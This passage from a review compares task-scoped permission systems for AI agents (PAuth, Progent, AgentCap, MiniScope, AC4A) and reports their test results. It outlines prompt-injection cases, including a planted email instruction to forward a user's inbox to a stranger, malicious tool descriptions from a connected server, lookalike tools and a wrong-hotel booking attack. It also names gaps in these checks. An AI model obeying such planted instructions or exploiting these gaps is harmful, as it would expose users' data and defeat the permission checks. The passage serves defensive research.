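The test covered 100 ordinary tasks and 634 calls that the researchers had altered by changing values, substituting tools or skipping conditions. PAuth accepted every ordinary task without asking the user, although 44 of them needed at least three calls. For every altered call, it asked the user, who could still approve the call. Four language models made no errors on the cases from AgentDojo.

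Because the researchers altered the calls directly, the test shows that the check works, but not how an attacker might get around it. Better injection text wouldn't help an attacker, since PAuth is already designed for a hostile agent. The translation in step 2 is a more promising target. Sharma and colleagues consider it safe because the model has no access to outside data. But each server also receives descriptions of the tools on every other connected server. If those descriptions contain free text, a malicious server could plant instructions there, as in the WhatsApp attack.

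PAuth also requires each service to run a language model, and each service receives the full text of the request, including parts that concern other services.

### When the request doesn't say enough

All four systems have difficulty when the agent learns what to do only as it works. In Shi and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The tasks are to summarize the user's recent messages and post the summary to Slack. One of those messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

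If the permission never changes, the agent can open Alice's email and do nothing else. If a program may expand the permission after reading the emails, either Alice's list or the stranger's instruction could cause it to grant more. The two arrive in the same way and may look alike, but the user chose to trust Alice. A safe expansion therefore has to depend on the source of the instruction, not on how reasonable it sounds.

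The systems handle this problem differently. Progent asks for approval when Alice's list calls for new tools, and it would ask again if the planted text led the model to propose sending mail to the stranger. PAuth treats any value that depends on reading a document as unknown, so it refers every call containing one to the user. AgentCap lets a developer mark certain fields as trusted in advance, which doesn't suit email because anyone may write the text. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) proposes that, for coding agents, a program predict what permissions the task will need and set an upper limit before the agent reads any project files or tool output. Sub-agents receive their permissions from within that limit. This prevents an attacker from raising the limit, but the agent can't finish its work if the limit is too low, and misuse is still possible if it is too high.

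An approval prompt is the usual workaround, but for open-ended work such as Alice's list, the prompts appear when the user hoped to leave the agent unattended.

### Wrong readings and wrong rules

A permission narrowed to a single task is only as accurate as the program's reading of the request. If the company has two contacts called Dana and the program picks the wrong one, the rule will allow the message to her and block the message to the accountant, the Dana the user meant. Sharma and colleagues assume that requests are unambiguous and treat ambiguity as a separate problem. They are right that a broad scope is excessive even for a clear request. To handle ambiguity, they suggest that the agent restate the request and wait for the user to confirm it, which would let the user spot the wrong Dana if the restatement included her full address.

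Generated rules fail in other ways too. On ASB, most of the attacks Progent missed used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues think people would struggle to tell them apart without knowing which tools to trust. If PAuth's translation breaks the permitted format three times in a row, the service authorises nothing and asks the user about each call. A well-formed but wrong translation would be more dangerous, because the service would accept the wrong call without asking.

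People make mistakes in rules as well. AgentCap includes a program that checks for contradictions. In a customer-service policy, it found that no agent could ever delete a customer because one rule required a permission that another excluded. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) calls Progent's handwritten policies error-prone and warns that hostile tool results may loosen its rules during an update. The warning seems to concern an earlier version of Progent, since the solver now detects every expansion, but it still applies when a user approves one.

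Some attacks can succeed even when the permission rules are correct. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that persuade an agent to book the wrong hotel. The user asked the agent to book a hotel, so even a narrow permission that allowed the task would also allow the attack, unless the user had already named the hotel.

### Services with broad permissions, and use in practice

Few services can themselves enforce a permission limited to one file and one recipient. MiniScope, AgentCap and Progent therefore check calls before they reach the service. MiniScope keeps the user's real credential, which is still broad, and gives the agent only a session token. Progent can run as a separate program between an existing agent and its tool servers, but then it doesn't check calls to tools built into the agent. PAuth puts the check inside the service, and a service that hasn't installed it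 accepts calls as before.

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) extends such checks to agents that use a web browser. Each application describes its data as a hierarchy, such as year, month and day for a calendar, so the user can let an agent read only the entries for 15 October. AC4A intercepts each request and page interaction and compares it with the permissions the user has chosen. The evidence is two case studies, a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking, which show that the method can work but do not measure how often it stops attacks or interferes with the agent's task.

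There is little evidence from everyday use. Shi and colleagues connected Progent to working products, including LangChain and the coding agent OpenHands. About 1% of attacks succeeded, but the tasks and attacks came from the AgentDojo benchmark. Dantuluri and Sundi write that their employer's commercial product applies similar principles in production, but their measurements come from a separate demonstration program, and the product assigns permissions by role and attribute, which is broader than a single task. Surapani and colleagues found few documented deployments that reliably keep an agent's actions within what a person delegated, trace each action to that person and let them contest it afterwards.
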